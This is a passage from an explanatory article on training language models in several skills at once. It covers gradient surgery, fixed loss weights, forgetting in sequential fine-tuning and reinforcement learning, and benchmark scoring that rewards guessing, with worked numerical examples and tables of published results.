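where |g_B|² is the dot product of B's gradient with itself. In the example, this is (3, 1) + (1/5)(−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). The dot product of (2.8, 1.4) with B's gradient is zero, so the step no longer changes B's loss, to first order. It still lowers A's loss by 0.98, compared with 1.0 before.

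In joint training, PCGrad does the same to B's gradient, which becomes (−0.7, 2.1), and adds the two results together.

| Gradient used for the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A's gradient, (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| A's gradient after surgery, (2.8, 1.4) | −0.98 | 0 |
| Sum of both gradients, (2, 3) | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Sum after surgery on both, (2.1, 3.5) | −0.98 | −0.49 |

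The plain sum already lowers both losses despite the conflict. It would raise B's loss only if A's gradient were more than five times as large as it is here. With A's gradient at (18, 6), for example, the plain sum raises B's loss by 0.1, while the sum after surgery lowers it by 0.49. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict isn't harmful by itself. They expect trouble when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, a combination they call the "tragic triad". In their tests on robot tasks with reinforcement learning, PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

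Gradient surgery can't help when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as (1, 0) and (−2, 0) do. It reduces both to zero and training stops, though no small step from there could have lowered both losses. With two skills and smooth losses, the gradients are exactly opposed at every point on the Pareto frontier, unless one of them is already zero. The gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) are only about 98° apart, so both skills can still improve. Conflicting gradients are therefore common well short of the frontier, and finding them doesn't show that a model has reached a limit.

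### Would a weighted sum do as well?

The simpler alternative is to choose a fixed weight for each skill and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. Changing the data mixture has much the same effect, since a skill that fills 80% of each batch gets 80% of the weight. Two papers from 2022 argued that PCGrad and similar methods do no better than fixed weights.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) tested the simplest version, which gives every task the same weight, on image tasks and simulated robot tasks. They combined it with standard techniques to prevent overfitting and stabilise training, and none of the specialised methods consistently beat it. They suspect that plain training looked weak in earlier robot experiments because those experiments didn't put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. PCGrad, one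 of the specialised methods, was also about 35 times slower than plain training on a set of 40 tasks involving photographs of faces, because it had to compute a separate gradient for each task.

They also proved that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights of the losses at every step. In the example, the gradient after surgery, (2.1, 3.5), equals 1.1 times A's gradient plus 1.2 times B's. Setting the weights to 1.1 and 1.2 would have produced the same step.

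In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and four other specialised methods with fixed weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese, and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off frontier between the two languages. All five specialised methods reached this frontier, but none got beyond it. The weights these methods assigned hardly changed during most runs, so in practice they behaved like fixed weights.

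Xin and colleagues attribute the gains that many earlier papers reported to poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only a few learning rates (step sizes), and Xin and colleagues found that the choice of which three to try changed the results six to seven times as much as the random starting conditions did. A new method can easily seem better if the old one was tested with a bad set of learning rates.

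Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. For roughly the same slowdown, Xin and colleagues could train a model with 187 million parameters instead of 120 million, and the larger model had a better frontier for both languages. So at least some of the trade-off between French and Chinese came from the model's size, and gradient surgery was a poor use of the extra compute.

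Later work has mostly supported the critics. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that equal weights often do as well as the specialised methods, and identifies high memory use as the main obstacle to methods that work on gradients. *AutoScale* (2025) agrees that weighted sums usually match or beat other methods, but notes that finding good weights efficiently is still an open problem.

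Weighted sums can also miss part of the frontier. Suppose a developer can choose among three models whose losses on two skills are (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2.8, 2.8). The third model is on the frontier, because neither of the others beats it on both skills. Yet no choice of weights selects it. With equal weights, for example, its average loss is 2.8, while the other two average 2.5.

The reasoning behind PCGrad is less clear with more than two tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. PCGrad also does almost nothing when gradients are nearly at right angles. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found such a case in models that both interpret and generate images, where PCGrad was practically the same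 as adding the gradients.

Hoang and colleagues report more encouraging results for gradient surgery. They fine-tuned four language models on eight languages at once, using PCGrad and two related methods. All three methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on every model, by 1.6 to 2.9 points on average across the eight languages. They also beat fine-tuning with balanced amounts of each language, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. But Hoang and colleagues didn't compare the methods with a range of tuned weights, so Xin and colleagues' objection could still apply. Gradients conflicted much more in Llama 3, which started out weaker in these languages, than in Qwen3, where they mostly agreed. Some conflict may disappear as models improve.

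### Chat and mathematics in both orders

Developers of leading models use reinforcement learning for several domains. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), they typically either mix the domains in one run or train separate models and merge them. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied both mixing domains and training on them one after another.

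Cai and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The reward in mathematics depended on whether the final answer was correct, while in chat it came from a second model that scored the responses. Each domain had about 8,000 prompts, and the models went through each set twice. The researchers then averaged the scores from three mathematics tests and, separately, from three chat tests. One chat test is scored from −100 to 100, so a chat average can be negative.

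| Training of the Qwen model | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both mixed equally | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Chat lost far more than mathematics in either training order, but the order determined how the loss happened. When chat came first, later training on mathematics lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. When mathematics came first, later training on chat lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points, but the model had trouble learning chat, and its chat score ended 9.6 points below that of the model trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues call this difficulty "rigidity". When chat came first, rigidity lowered the mathematics score by only 0.9 points according to their table, though their text gives 1.3.

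Cai and colleagues attribute the rigidity to low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A choice between two tokens at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, while a choice at 99% and 1% has 0.06. Training on mathematics usually lowered the entropy, and training on chat raised it. A model with low entropy makes similar attempts each time, so reinforcement learning has less variety to select from. They therefore recommend starting with the domain that keeps entropy high, in this case chat.

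This advice doesn't work for their Llama model. Training on chat and then mathematics left Llama with a chat score of −0.1, while the reverse order gave it 31.0. A Llama model trained only on chat scored slightly lower, at 29.2, so learning mathematics first caused no rigidity. Forgetting appeared in both models, but rigidity appeared only in Qwen.

Mixing the domains didn't solve the problem for Qwen. The mixed model, which was also trained on mathematics, had as much chat training as the chat specialist but scored 9.9 points lower on chat. This suggests negative transfer, though nearly all of the loss came from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The mixed model won 26.2% of these comparisons, against 57.2% for the specialist. It did slightly better than the specialist on a second chat test, WildBench, and scored 40.7 on the third,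 a creative writing test, compared with the specialist's 41.7.

Cai and colleagues also tried mixtures with 90% mathematics or 90% chat. Even the model trained on 90% mathematics didn't match the mathematics specialist, and they concluded that adjusting the proportions isn't enough.

### Surgery on one module at a time

A language model has many modules, including attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and blocks that process each token on its own. Cai and colleagues found that chat and mathematics conflicted much more in some modules than in others. Their method, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies PCGrad to each module separately.

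If we add a second module to the earlier example, where A's gradient is (2, 0) and B's is (1, 0), the dot product is −1 in the first module, 2 in the second and 1 for the whole model. Because the overall dot product is positive, PCGrad leaves the gradients unchanged, and a step for A lowers B's loss by 0.1. Surgery on the first module alone increases the reduction in B's loss to 0.2, while A's loss falls by 1.38 instead of 1.4.

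The next table compares the method with the alternatives. The overall average covers eleven tests, including some of instruction following and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Qwen: overall | Llama: mathematics | Llama: chat | Llama: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
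| Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixing with training signals rescaled by domain | 58.8 | 42.5 | 41.9 | – | – | – |
| Averaging separately trained models | 59.6 | 6.9 | 31.4 | – | – | – |
| Surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Surgery on each module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Surgery on each module gave the best overall average for both models, 4.5 points above plain mixing for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama. With it, Qwen scored higher on chat than the chat specialist and only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than the mathematics specialist. A model with 7 billion parameters evidently had room for both skills at close to specialist level, so the losses from plain mixing weren't due to a fixed limit on capacity.

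The benefit of applying surgery module by module is less certain. For Llama, this beat surgery on the whole model by only 0.1 points overall. Hoang and colleagues, who divided their models in several ways, also found that surgery on separate parts worked about as well as surgery on the whole model.

Some of the gains are also fragile. Qwen's improvement in mathematics over plain mixing, from 58.9 to 60.0, comes from about four more correct answers in 120 attempts at problems from the AIME competition. Most of its improvement in chat comes from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The tables don't show how much scores vary between repeated runs.

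When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, surgery on each module beat plain mixing by 5.3 points for Llama but only 0.4 for Qwen. With plain mixing, Qwen's chat score rose from 38.0 with two domains to 49.3 with three. Either the third domain helped with chat, or the two-domain score was unusually low. Training on the three domains one after another could severely damage performance. Qwen scored only 0.9 in mathematics after training on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following.

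They also tested applying surgery to only some modules. Leaving out the normalisation layers, which rescale activations and have very few parameters, sharply lowered performance in both chat and mathematics. Applying surgery only to the 1% of modules with the largest gradients helped chat but hurt mathematics. The surgery took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, so the slowdown that Kurin and colleagues measured is much less of a problem here, probably because there were only two domains and reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts.

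The study doesn't compare surgery with carefully tuned weights. Its main baseline is an equal mixture, and its two lopsided alternatives cover much less than the range of weights that Xin and colleagues tried. Surgery may simply have amounted to a better weighting of chat and mathematics than 50/50. That would still be useful to a developer who lacks the resources to search for good weights.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, tested the method, surgery on each module, on newer models in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, it averaged 45.6 out of 100, compared with 43.0 for plain mixing. On a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 32.7, compared with 35.1 for plain mixing. The lower average on the smaller model was due to code, where the method scored 8.8, below even the 17.5 of the model before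 reinforcement learning. It was slightly ahead of plain mixing in the other three domains.

Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which did better on both models. But on the smaller model, plain mixing with a small penalty for moving away from the original model was much simpler and did almost as well, averaging 37.0 compared with 37.4 for their method. On the larger model, the same penalty hardly helped.

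They also found that the angle between two gradients poorly predicted how much damage the next update would do. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) reports substantial losses even where the gradients were nearly at right angles.

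## Losing old skills when new ones are trained afterwards

When Cai and colleagues mixed chat and mathematics in one training run, training on each skill could restore some of the performance lost by training on the other. A developer who adds a skill to a finished model often trains on that skill alone, so the old skills decline without being restored. Researchers call this loss forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small neural networks that learned one thing after another, and called it catastrophic interference.

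The word "forgetting" is a little misleading here, because a model forgets only when new training changes its parameters. People can forget a language just by not speaking it for years, but a model's parameters stay the same when nobody is training it.

### Why a trained skill is exposed

The first-order formula for conflicting updates predicts the damage to an old skill from that skill's gradient. But training on a skill lowers its loss until the gradient is close to zero, so for a well-trained skill the formula predicts almost no damage, whatever the new training does. The damage then depends on the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as a parameter moves. For one parameter near its best value,

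ΔL ≈ ½ κ δ²

where κ is the curvature and δ is the change in the parameter. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 where the curvature is 100, and by only 0.005 where it is 1. Moving twice as far does four times the damage, and moving up is as bad as moving down.

Suppose an old skill depends on two parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The new skill requires only that the changes to the two parameters add up to 0.2. Gradient descent on the new skill changes both parameters equally, by 0.1 each, which raises the old skill's loss by 0.505. Moving only the second parameter, by 0.2, would teach the new skill equally well and raise the old skill's loss by 0.02. The model had room for both skills, and about 96% of the damage was unnecessary.

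When a model has had little training on a skill, the gradient for that skill is still large, so later training on something related may well improve it. The same training can harm the skill in a model that has already mastered it.

Ding and colleagues found a clear case of a model losing an old skill when they applied reinforcement learning to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training the original model on question answering raised its mathematics score from 43.2 to 55.3. But after the model had trained on code and mathematics, training on question answering lowered its mathematics score from 66.5 to 59.9.

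### Copying solutions or finding them

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new skill. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They fine-tuned two others on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. The larger model wrote one set of solutions in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length, and the other set without it.

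The researchers then gave each copy four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and health exams) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
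| Fine-tuning on other solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These are averages of the individual test scores. The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.

Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning improved performance on all three groups of tasks. Fine-tuning improved performance on mathematics but greatly reduced it on the tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score dropped from 69.2 to about 42 after fine-tuning on either set of solutions, compared with 70.0 after reinforcement learning.

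Much of the average gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where all three trained copies rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 70. Without that test, the average rose from 36.6 to 37.5 after fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions and to 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions lowered the coding score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6.

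Some of the losses may be changes in default behaviour rather than losses of knowledge. HaluEval normally asks for a yes or no about whether an answer contains invented facts, and the fine-tuned copies scored 2.3 and 3.3 on it. Guessing would score far higher, so the copies had probably stopped answering in a form the test accepts.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other domains more consistently. Those models differ in many ways, so the comparison between copies is better evidence. But that comparison changes both the training method and the source of the solutions, because the fine-tuned copies learned from another model's solutions and the reinforcement learning copy learned from its own.

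The researchers suspect that fine-tuning distorts the model's internal representations, and they measured how far the average activations had moved. The shift doesn't explain the results very well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, it was 36.9 for the copy that used reinforcement learning and 38.2 for the copy that learned from "thinking" solutions, yet their scores differed by 32 points. The other fine-tuned copy had a shift of 113.7 and lost less.

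### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict forgetting under any training method. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. Because the balance between learning and forgetting varies with the training settings, they compared the two methods' Pareto frontiers, the best trade-offs each achieved, instead of single models.

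Scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat when reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, but fell substantially when fine-tuning did. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a steep drop on other tasks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

The best predictor was the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's:

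KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum is over possible outputs y, and π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, the divergence is about 0.02 for a trained model that gives them 60% and 40%, and about 1.61 for one that gives them 99% and 1%. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, so a developer could monitor it during training without testing any old skills.

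Testing this thoroughly on language models would have taken too much computing, so the researchers built a small network that recognised both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an even digit, any even answer counted as correct, so the network could call a 4 an 8. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer. Fine-tuning used labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct answers, so it could make the network replace answers that were already right.

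The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, and for 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to measurement noise. They may be right, but a gap this large could also have other causes.

Fine-tuning a network on the set of correct labels closest to its original outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network that had already been through reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. So reinforcement learning's advantage came from which outputs the network learned to give, and fine-tuning could match it with the right examples.

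Reinforcement learning tends to find such outputs because it learns from the model's own attempts. It can make an answer more likely only if the model already gives it sometimes, so among many good solutions it usually ends up at one close to where the model started. Lai and colleagues proposed instead that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differed in whether they learned from wrong answers and whether they used the model's own attempts or fixed examples. The methods that used the model's own attempts kept more of the old skills, even when they ignored wrong answers.

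For small changes, the KL divergence is half a curvature times the square of the change. That curvature is measured on the model's outputs for the new task, while the damage depends on the curvature of the old skill's loss. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand why the divergence predicts the damage. If it stopped doing so, a model could stay close to its original outputs on the new task and still lose an old skill.

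### Reinforcement learning forgets too

Three 2026 studies used reinforcement learning throughout, and all found losses in earlier skills. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, chat and instruction following, with 8,000 prompts for each.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
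| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Instructions, then chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Instructions, chat, then mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| The same order with CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 8.2 points and lowered scores in the other two domains, chat and instruction following, by an average of 1.0. Some of this small loss may be chance, since the drop in chat was 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.16 in the original model's chat score across repeated sets of responses. Training on instructions alone also lowered the other two domains by about 1.0 on average. Training on chat alone changed the other two by an average of only 0.1, because a loss of 1.9 points in mathematics nearly cancelled a gain of 2.0 in instruction following.

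The losses were larger when the training stages followed one another. Chat training lowered the mathematics score by 4.6 points when the model had already been trained on instructions, compared with 1.9 when it hadn't. Later mathematics training more than reversed this drop. Instruction following, which was trained first, had lost 1.9 points of its 9.9-point gain by the end.

Creative writing also got worse over the staged run, even though the model's overall chat score rose. The model scored 39.8 on a creative writing test at the end, down from 45.0 before any reinforcement learning. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 43.5 to 35.4. When chat was trained last instead of mathematics, the two models' scores rose to 48.1 and 46.8. The drop in creative writing resembles the complaint about GPT-5.2's prose, though three other language models judged the writing here, and the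 standard deviations were around 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CARE-RL, records how each training stage changed the parameters and finds the main directions of that change. In later stages, it splits each update into parts that point along the old directions, against them or at right angles to them. It multiplies the parts along them by 1.2 and the parts against them by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, suppose instruction training moved two parameters along (1, 0). If the update from chat training is (−0.5, 1), CARE-RL changes it to (−0.1, 1). An update of (0.5, 1) becomes (0.6, 1). Unlike gradient surgery, CARE-RL needs no gradients from the old skill, so the developer doesn't have to keep training on that skill.

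CARE-RL reduced the average loss in earlier domains from 1.5 points to 0.7 and raised the average over all eight tests from 48.3 to 50.7. However, CARE-RL also includes a better model for judging chat responses. Adding only the new judge raised the average to 49.4, and adding only the changes to the updates raised it to 49.5, so each accounts for roughly half of the gain. Modular Gradient Surgery averaged 49.3.

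The researchers also tried blocking all movement along the old directions, forwards or backwards. This cut the loss in earlier domains to 0.4 points, but the overall average was only 48.7, barely above ordinary staged training. Apparently, learning the new skills required some of the same directions. The boost of 1.2 for movement along the old directions also helped, which is slightly odd because the curvature formula implies that, at an exact minimum, going further is as harmful as going back. A single pass through 8,000 prompts may have left the model well short of the minimum, where going further still helps.

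### Mathematics after science

The damage can be much larger for some pairs of domains. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on one domain, then on a second, and tested it again on the first. The domains were mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems each.

| Domain trained first | Score before the second domain | Then mathematics | Then science | Then logic | Then puzzles |
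|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8 | – | 83.3 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Science | 38.3 | 25.4 | – | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Logic | 88.1 | 86.0 | 83.0 | – | 88.1 |
| Puzzles | 20.2 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 20.5 | – |

Eight of the twelve scores changed by no more than 1.2 points. The science score fell by 12.9 points after mathematics training, but the mathematics score did not fall after science training. Training on mathematics first also made the later science score slightly higher, at 40.8.

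This effect of order was consistent across runs. Yang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics, science and a third domain, either puzzles or logic, in every possible order. The final science score was between 35.9 and 39.4 in the six runs where mathematics came before science, and between 26.3 and 32.4 in the six where science came before mathematics. Mathematics scores were also higher when mathematics came before science, at 80.5 or more compared with at most 79.7. The third domain and its place in the order changed these scores much less.

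The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so 25.4 is about the score expected from guessing. Before any training, the model scored around 10, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The model may have learned how to answer such questions partly through science training, and mathematics training may have undone this. But logic and puzzle training hardly affected the science score, so if this is the explanation, something about mathematics training must be particularly disruptive. Yang and colleagues don't propose a mechanism.

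The effect of new training depends on what the model has already learned, as it did with question answering and mathematics in Ding and colleagues' study. Training the original model only on mathematics raised its science score by about 9 points. The same kind of training lowered the score only after the model had learned science.

Training skills in an unfavourable order can also make a new skill harder to learn. When the model was trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, it scored only 63.8 on logic, compared with 88.1 when it was trained on logic alone. Later training could not have overwritten the skill, because logic came last. This looks like what Cai and colleagues called rigidity.

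| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The best order matched the specialists on average, and mixing the domains beat them, though it lost 2.3 points in mathematics. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore had enough room for all three skills, so limited capacity doesn't explain the 13-point gap between the worst order and the specialists.

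### Which parameters do the damage

Ding and colleagues tried to find out where in the model such damage occurs. They trained their Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. The code score fell by only about 2 points after the code stage, and the question answering score did not fall after its stage.

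The gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly at right angles, so they did not predict this. When the researchers trained a separate specialist model for each domain, between 77% and 89% of the parameters barely changed. The specialists also mostly differed in which neurons changed (neurons here are units in the blocks that process each token on its own). Of the neurons that changed most in either of two specialists, fewer than 19% were among the most changed in both.

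The domains still used many of the same neurons, so training in one can damage performance in another even when the two change different parts of the model. Mathematics and question answering shared about half of their most active neurons, while creative writing shared less than a third with any other domain.

To test this account, the researchers looked for neurons that both mathematics and question answering used heavily, that training on question answering had changed a lot, and that the two domains had pushed in opposing directions. They then reset these neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage, without any further training.

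| What they reset | Share reset | Mathematics score | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 59.90 | 0 |
| Random neurons | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% |
| Neurons that met all three conditions | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% |
| Without the condition on direction | 1.3% | 60.53 | 9.6% |
| Without the condition on shared use | 1.3% | 61.11 | 18.3% |
| Neurons and attention parameters | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% |

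The largest reset recovered 57.4% of the mathematics performance lost when the model learned question answering, and lowered question answering by only 0.13 points. This is strong evidence that the model could have learned question answering with much less damage to mathematics. The explanation is less certain. Shared use is central to it, but dropping that condition lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful in a single run. The direction and size of the changes seem to matter more. The main results also compare only the small reset with a random one, so it isn't clear how much a random reset of 9.8% would have recovered.

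The curvature measurements fit the theory at the start of the question-answering stage. The mathematics loss was 4 to 7 times as curved along the direction that the largest reset reversed as along random directions, so question answering had moved the model in a direction to which mathematics was unusually sensitive. Later in that stage, the curvature along this direction turned negative, which can't happen at a minimum, so the model had left the region where the simple formula applies. Ding and colleagues use a version of the formula that averages the curvature over the whole path and keeps the first-order term, but they haven't measured that average.

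A short return to mathematics training at the end of the sequence raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, almost its earlier level. The creative writing score dropped by 0.6 points, and scores in the other two domains rose slightly. The average over the four domains was 66.4, compared with 65.6 for a model trained on all four together. Because the mathematical skill came back so easily, it was probably still in the parameters in some form. A model from another family, Phi, also got worse at mathematics after training on question answering, though by less, and recovered with a short refresh.

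### Learning Welsh at no visible cost

However, in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) found training runs that taught a model a great deal with no apparent loss of its existing skills. The model, Janus-Pro-7B, uses one set of parameters to interpret images, generate images and write text. They trained it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them, called an adapter.

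They chose subjects that the model handled badly, because training on a familiar subject hardly changes a model and so is unlikely to make it forget much. They measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Training lowered perplexity on Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6, and on medical abstracts from 12.8 to 8.4. The MMLU score was 49.2% before training, 49.0% after training on Welsh and 49.5% after training on medical abstracts, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Scores on two tests of image understanding didn't change detectably either.

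Both adapters learned from outside text, as Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned copies did, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause large losses. The small size of the changes may partly explain the difference. The Welsh adapter changed the affected parameters by only 1.9%, and the medical one by 1.7%. Most of these runs also penalized KL divergence from the original model, though MMLU scores held up in similar runs without the penalty.

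The tests probably matter as much. Colasurdo and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so the model never had to write an answer. Huan and colleagues found some of their largest losses in instruction following, which requires a suitable response as well as knowledge. Colasurdo and colleagues didn't test instruction following, though they note that the text adapters visibly changed it. A broad test like MMLU can also miss small losses. Its standard error was 1.3 points, too large to reliably detect the 1.0-point average loss that mathematics training caused in the *CARE-RL* study.

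General knowledge from pre-training may also be harder to damage than a skill the model has just learned. To check whether the model keeps newly learned skills, the researchers continued training the same adapter after Welsh, first on drawing in an anime style and then on medicine.

| Stage | Perplexity on Welsh | Perplexity on general English | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.7 | 13.7 | 48.1% |
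| After Welsh | 9.6 | 12.2 | 47.7% |
| After anime drawing | 4,634 | 229.8 | 47.2% |
| After medicine | 40.8 | 12.1 | 47.7% |

(The MMLU scores here come from a smaller set of questions.)

After the drawing stage, the model was a hundred times worse at Welsh than before it had learned any, and when asked for English text, it produced only blank space. Yet the same drawing training, applied to the original model, left English perplexity almost unchanged at 13.8. The MMLU score barely changed even while the model couldn't write a word, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. When medicine was trained first and Welsh last, the drawing stage did even more damage, and MMLU dropped from 48.1% to 44.0%.

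A large learning rate made the collapse worse but wasn't the only cause. With a fifth of the learning rate, the model learned much less of the drawing style, yet Welsh perplexity still rose to 669. The researchers can't tell whether the collapse comes from reusing one adapter or from the accumulated change to the parameters. They ran most stages only once, but the text collapsed again when they repeated the drawing stage with a different random start.

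The researchers traced the damage to the training objective. The loss for drawing, including its KL penalty, depended only on the model's image outputs, so nothing corrected the text outputs as the shared parameters changed. When they added a penalty on changes to the text outputs, English no longer collapsed (perplexity ended at 13.5), and the model learned the drawing style just as well.

The model's performance in Welsh still got much worse, with a perplexity of 168.8. The penalty pulled the text outputs towards those of the original model, which performed very poorly in Welsh. Protecting a newly learned skill would require a penalty based on a copy of the model saved after it learned that skill.

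## Skills that call for opposite behaviour

Some trade-offs would remain even if later training never damaged an earlier skill, because two goals can call for different responses to the same prompt. A larger model would still have to give one or the other.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can guess or reply "I don't know". One test gives a point for a right answer and ignores errors, so a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Another test also subtracts a point for each error, so a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Abstaining earns 0 on both. A model that can't distinguish the two tests will score lower than it could on one of them.

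Suppose two tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a blank, but only the second deducts a point for a wrong answer. At 60% confidence, a guess earns 0.6 points on average on the first test and 0.2 on the second, so guessing is best on both. Below 50% confidence, guessing is still best on the first test, but leaving the answer blank is best on the second. A larger model may know more answers and so have fewer questions in that range, but the conflict remains for those that are left.

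Telling the model the scoring rule removes the conflict entirely. It can then guess on the first test and abstain on the second, which is the best it can do on each. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose adding such a rule to every question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points. At confidence c, an answer earns on average

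c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues note that one model could be the best at every threshold if the questions state it. If they don't, no model can be, except one that is always correct.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". Training a model to admit uncertainty may therefore lower its scores, even though it knows as much as before.

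### Safety and reasoning

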